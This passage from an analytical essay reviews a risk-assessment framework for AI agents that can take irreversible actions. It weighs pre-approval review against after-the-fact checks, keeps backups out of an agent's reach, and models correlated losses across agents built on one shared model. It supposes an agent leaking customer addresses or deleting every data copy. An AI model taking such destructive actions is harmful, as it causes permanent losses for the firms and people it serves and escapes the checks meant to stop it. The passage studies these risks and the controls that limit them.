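3. Only prevention reduces irreversible losses. Review and undo have no effect on them, and each irreversible event costs at least θ.
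4. The organisation judges risk by expected shortfall and considers a limited list of possible attackers.

The third assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. Undo can't reverse an irreversible action, but review may be able to stop one, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. If review blocks the action with probability q, the lower limit shrinks to (1 − q) times its original value, and review can partly replace prevention.

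At the bookings firm, an employee who approves each email before it is sent might catch 90% of the disclosures. The limit would then fall from $50,000 to $5,000, and the owner's $20,000 would become achievable. An employee who reads the emails the next day would not lower the limit. The result is therefore convincing for checks made after the action, but much less so for approval beforehand.

Even requiring approval beforehand may not be enough for an agent that runs very often. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, about 6.6 in every 10,000 sessions still ended in an irreversible action, even though review could block such actions. At a million sessions a year, that rate would produce about 660 irreversible actions.

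Where the firm keeps its backups can determine whether a deletion is irreversible, because an agent can cause a permanent loss only if it can delete every copy. Moving the nightly copy out of the agent's reach therefore works as prevention, although it looks like an improvement in recovery. This is why the firm gained so much more from the move than from faster restores. No similar step exists for the leaked addresses, so the assessment should show the worst scenario next to the average and set a separate limit for each.

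### Catastrophes that nobody can rehearse

A drill measures how well staff recover from an event somebody has thought of. It can't show how well they would recover from an unprecedented catastrophe, and people might forget this when an assessment is full of precise figures.

This objection is right, but organisations can partly prepare for events they can't measure. Nagaraj and Lee recommend reverse stress testing, a banking method that starts from failure and works backwards to its possible causes. The bookings firm has $1 million in the bank. A 6.5-hour outage costs $13,000, which leaves $987,000, enough to cover 329 hours of lost data. The firm would fail if an agent destroyed every copy from the past 13.7 days. Its staff can list the ways this could happen, such as through a single administrator's laptop that holds the passwords for both companies, without knowing how likely any of them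 is.

Several organisations might also need help at once. Nagaraj and Lee's simulation compares the reserve that each agent needs to cover all but the worst 1% of outcomes. A single agent needed $2,245. In a group of 256 independent agents, the reserve fell to $153 per agent, because large losses rarely coincided. When all 256 used the same underlying model, it fell only to $782. These figures are again illustrative, but the reasoning also applies to restores. If the same model made the same mistake at hundreds of firms on one afternoon, their requests would reach the cloud host's support team together. The bookings firm would then be down for much longer than its drill on a quiet day had suggested.

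Neither measure applies when no earlier state can be restored, such as after a death. The assessor should write "not recoverable" on the form and leave the hours blank, because readers would take a zero to mean that nothing was lost or that recovery was immediate.
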